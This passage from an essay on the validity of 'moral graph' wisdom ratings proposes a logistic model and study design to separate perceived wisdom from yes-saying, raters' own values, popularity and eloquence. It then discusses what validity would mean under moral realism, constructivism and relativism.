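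These parents could also help test whether curiosity makes discipline unnecessary, which it must do to count as wiser under the 2024 paper's definition. Researchers could ask those who moved to curiosity what they considered the last time their child refused to do homework. If most still considered discipline, curiosity would not be wiser in the paper's sense, no matter how many raters approved of the story. It could still be wiser in the ordinary sense, but then the raters and the researchers would mean different things by the word.

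A remaining problem is that parents who change their approach differ from those who don't, perhaps because discipline never worked for their children. Researchers could run a randomised trial in which some parents who rely on discipline try curiosity for six months, and some who rely on curiosity try discipline. Following instructions for six months is not the same as living by a value, but these parents would not have chosen the change because it suited their child.

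### One study to separate the explanations

Earlier sections described separate tests for yes-saying, own values, popularity and eloquence. One large study could combine them. For a story about a move from value A to value B, the log-odds that rater $r$ says yes would be

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = (w_B - w_A) + a_r + h\,(H_{rB} - H_{rA}) + c\,(q_B - q_A) + s\,E.$$

Here $w$ is a value's wisdom score and $a_r$ is the rater's general tendency to say yes. $H$ is 1 if the rater holds the value and 0 otherwise, and $q$ is the share of people the rater is told hold it. $E$ is 1 for an eloquent story and 0 for a plain one. The coefficients $h$, $c$ and $s$ measure how strongly the rater's own values, popularity and style affect the answer.

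| Term | What researchers randomise | What they compare |
|---|---|---|
| Wisdom difference | Direction of the story | A→B with B→A |
| Yes tendency | Direction, across several stories for each rater | How often each rater approves in either direction |
| Own value | Which raters read which story | People who hold A, B or neither |
| Popularity | The figures raters see | The same story with different figures |
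| Style | Plain or eloquent version | The same reasons in different prose |

Researchers can't randomly assign people's values, so the own-value term is the least secure part of the model. People who hold B may approve of it out of loyalty or because they know it better, and the model can't separate these reasons. But if the software stops matching stories to raters' own values, every transition will at least get ratings from people on both sides of it.

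Suppose the wisdom difference is 0.4 in favour of curiosity, the yes tendency is 0.5 and $c$ is 1. Raters who hold neither value read a plain story and see that the two values are equally common. They approve of the move to curiosity 71% of the time ($0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9$) and of the move to discipline 52% of the time ($-0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1$). Half the difference between 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.4, which recovers the wisdom difference.

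Now suppose the figures are 80% of people living by discipline and 20% by curiosity. Approval becomes 57% for the move to curiosity and 67% for the move to discipline. The arrow reverses, although the wisdom scores are the same.

If ratings depend only on popularity, raters who believe two values are equally common should approve of both directions equally often, for every pair. The wisdom scores would then all be the same apart from sampling error. If raters are instead shown figures that make one value more common, swapping the figures should reverse the direction they favour. After showing the figures, researchers should also ask raters how common they think each value is, because raters who don't believe the figures would make the effect of popularity look weaker than it is.

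The results would be harder to interpret if the wisdom scores differed but closely followed how common the values really are. This could happen because wise values have become common, or because raters prefer what is familiar regardless of the figures. The most informative pairs would be those in which the rarer value gets the higher score, especially if people who have lived by both values also consider it wiser.

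With 60 pairs of values and 3,000 raters who read six stories each, the study would collect 18,000 ratings, or 150 for each direction of each pair. That is at least twelve times as many as the 2024 study collected. Each wisdom difference would be measured to within roughly 0.25, which is precise enough to detect the 0.4 difference in the example. The equation also assumes that each influence is equally strong for every transition, so researchers should check whether, for instance, eloquence helps curiosity more than it helps discipline.

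Even a large wisdom difference would not prove that raters perceive wisdom. The term $w$ captures whatever makes a value attractive after the model accounts for the other influences, and that could include prestige or charm. Researchers would still have to compare $w$ with ratings of liking.

### What validity means if moral facts exist, and if they don't

Moral realists believe there are facts about which values are wiser, independent of what anyone thinks. On this view, a rating is valid if it matches those facts. Good results on all these tests would make a rating more likely to be valid, but everybody could share a mistake that none of the tests reveals.

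A constructivist thinks a moral judgment is correct if it would survive the right procedure, such as reflection by well-informed people who are free from pressure. On this view, controls for conformity and persuasive writing help create the conditions under which ratings can be correct. It is hard to say what makes a procedure right without choosing it for the answers it gives.

For a relativist, a rating is valid if it fits a community's standards. Cultural consensus theory would then be close to the right method, and many popularity effects would no longer be errors. But a community's standards may imply something most of its members haven't noticed, as the Germantown settlers argued in the case of slavery, so even a relativist shouldn't simply count votes.

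Schamberger (2021), in *The metaethical dilemma of epistemic democracy*, argues that both realism and its rivals cause trouble for people who defend democracy because it reaches correct decisions. Such defences often rely on Condorcet's result about majorities. If 600 independent voters are each 55% likely to be right, the majority is right more than 99% of the time. If voters are on average less than 50% likely to be right, adding more of them makes the majority almost certain to be wrong.

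Schamberger argues that if moral realism is true and voters are competent, democracies should reach very similar decisions, because moral facts don't vary between countries. But democracies disagree about euthanasia, drugs and same-sex marriage. Different circumstances might justify different laws, but he doubts they explain most of the disagreement. He imagines British and American legislators settling permanently in each other's countries and swapping seats, and expects they would change the laws there a great deal.

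If correctness instead depends on a community's norms or its majority's views, legislators may be able to identify the correct decision but often aren't trying to, because some follow their conscience and others their party. This view also leaves little room to criticise a policy that fits the prevailing norms. Schamberger doesn't think the dilemma is inescapable, but wants defenders of democracy to say which account of morality they rely on.

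The dilemma applies to wisdom ratings with some changes. A realist should expect raters in different countries to agree on most arrows when the context is the same. Klingefjord and colleagues studied only Americans and say they don't yet know how their process would work in countries such as Nigeria and China. Their arrows apply only in particular contexts, so the researchers could attribute disagreement to differences in context. That explanation would be convincing only if they had specified the relevant differences before collecting the ratings.

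The problem of mixed motives is easier to solve for raters than for legislators, because researchers can tell raters which question to answer. Without that instruction, one parent may give their own judgment while another reports what their community would say.

A defender of moral graphs could reply that the ratings don't have to match any right answer. A company has to choose some behaviour for its model, and a fair process may be enough to make the choice legitimate. Mulligan distinguishes group decisions where no choice is correct and the aim is to treat everyone fairly, as when friends with different tastes choose a restaurant, from decisions like doctors choosing a treatment, where the aim is to save the patient. He thinks most political disputes are more like the doctors' case, because people who argue about abortion believe there is a right answer.

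Asking "did this person become wiser?" also seems to assume that there is a right answer. If only fairness mattered, an ordinary vote would be simpler and easier to understand. Klingefjord and colleagues rejected voting because they thought it would miss the wisest values, so anyone who defends the moral graph only as fair drops their main reason for building it.

The researchers do have some evidence that people like the process. Participants rated it higher on every relevant survey question than similar groups rated a process in which people vote on each other's short statements. But the survey did not ask whether participants thought the right people had been consulted, or how they would feel about a model trained on the graph.

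A fair process also needs most of the same controls. Suppose participants learned that an arrow in the graph disappears when someone rewrites its story in plain prose. They could reasonably object that the arrow depended on GPT-4's writing, even if there is no fact about which value is wiser.
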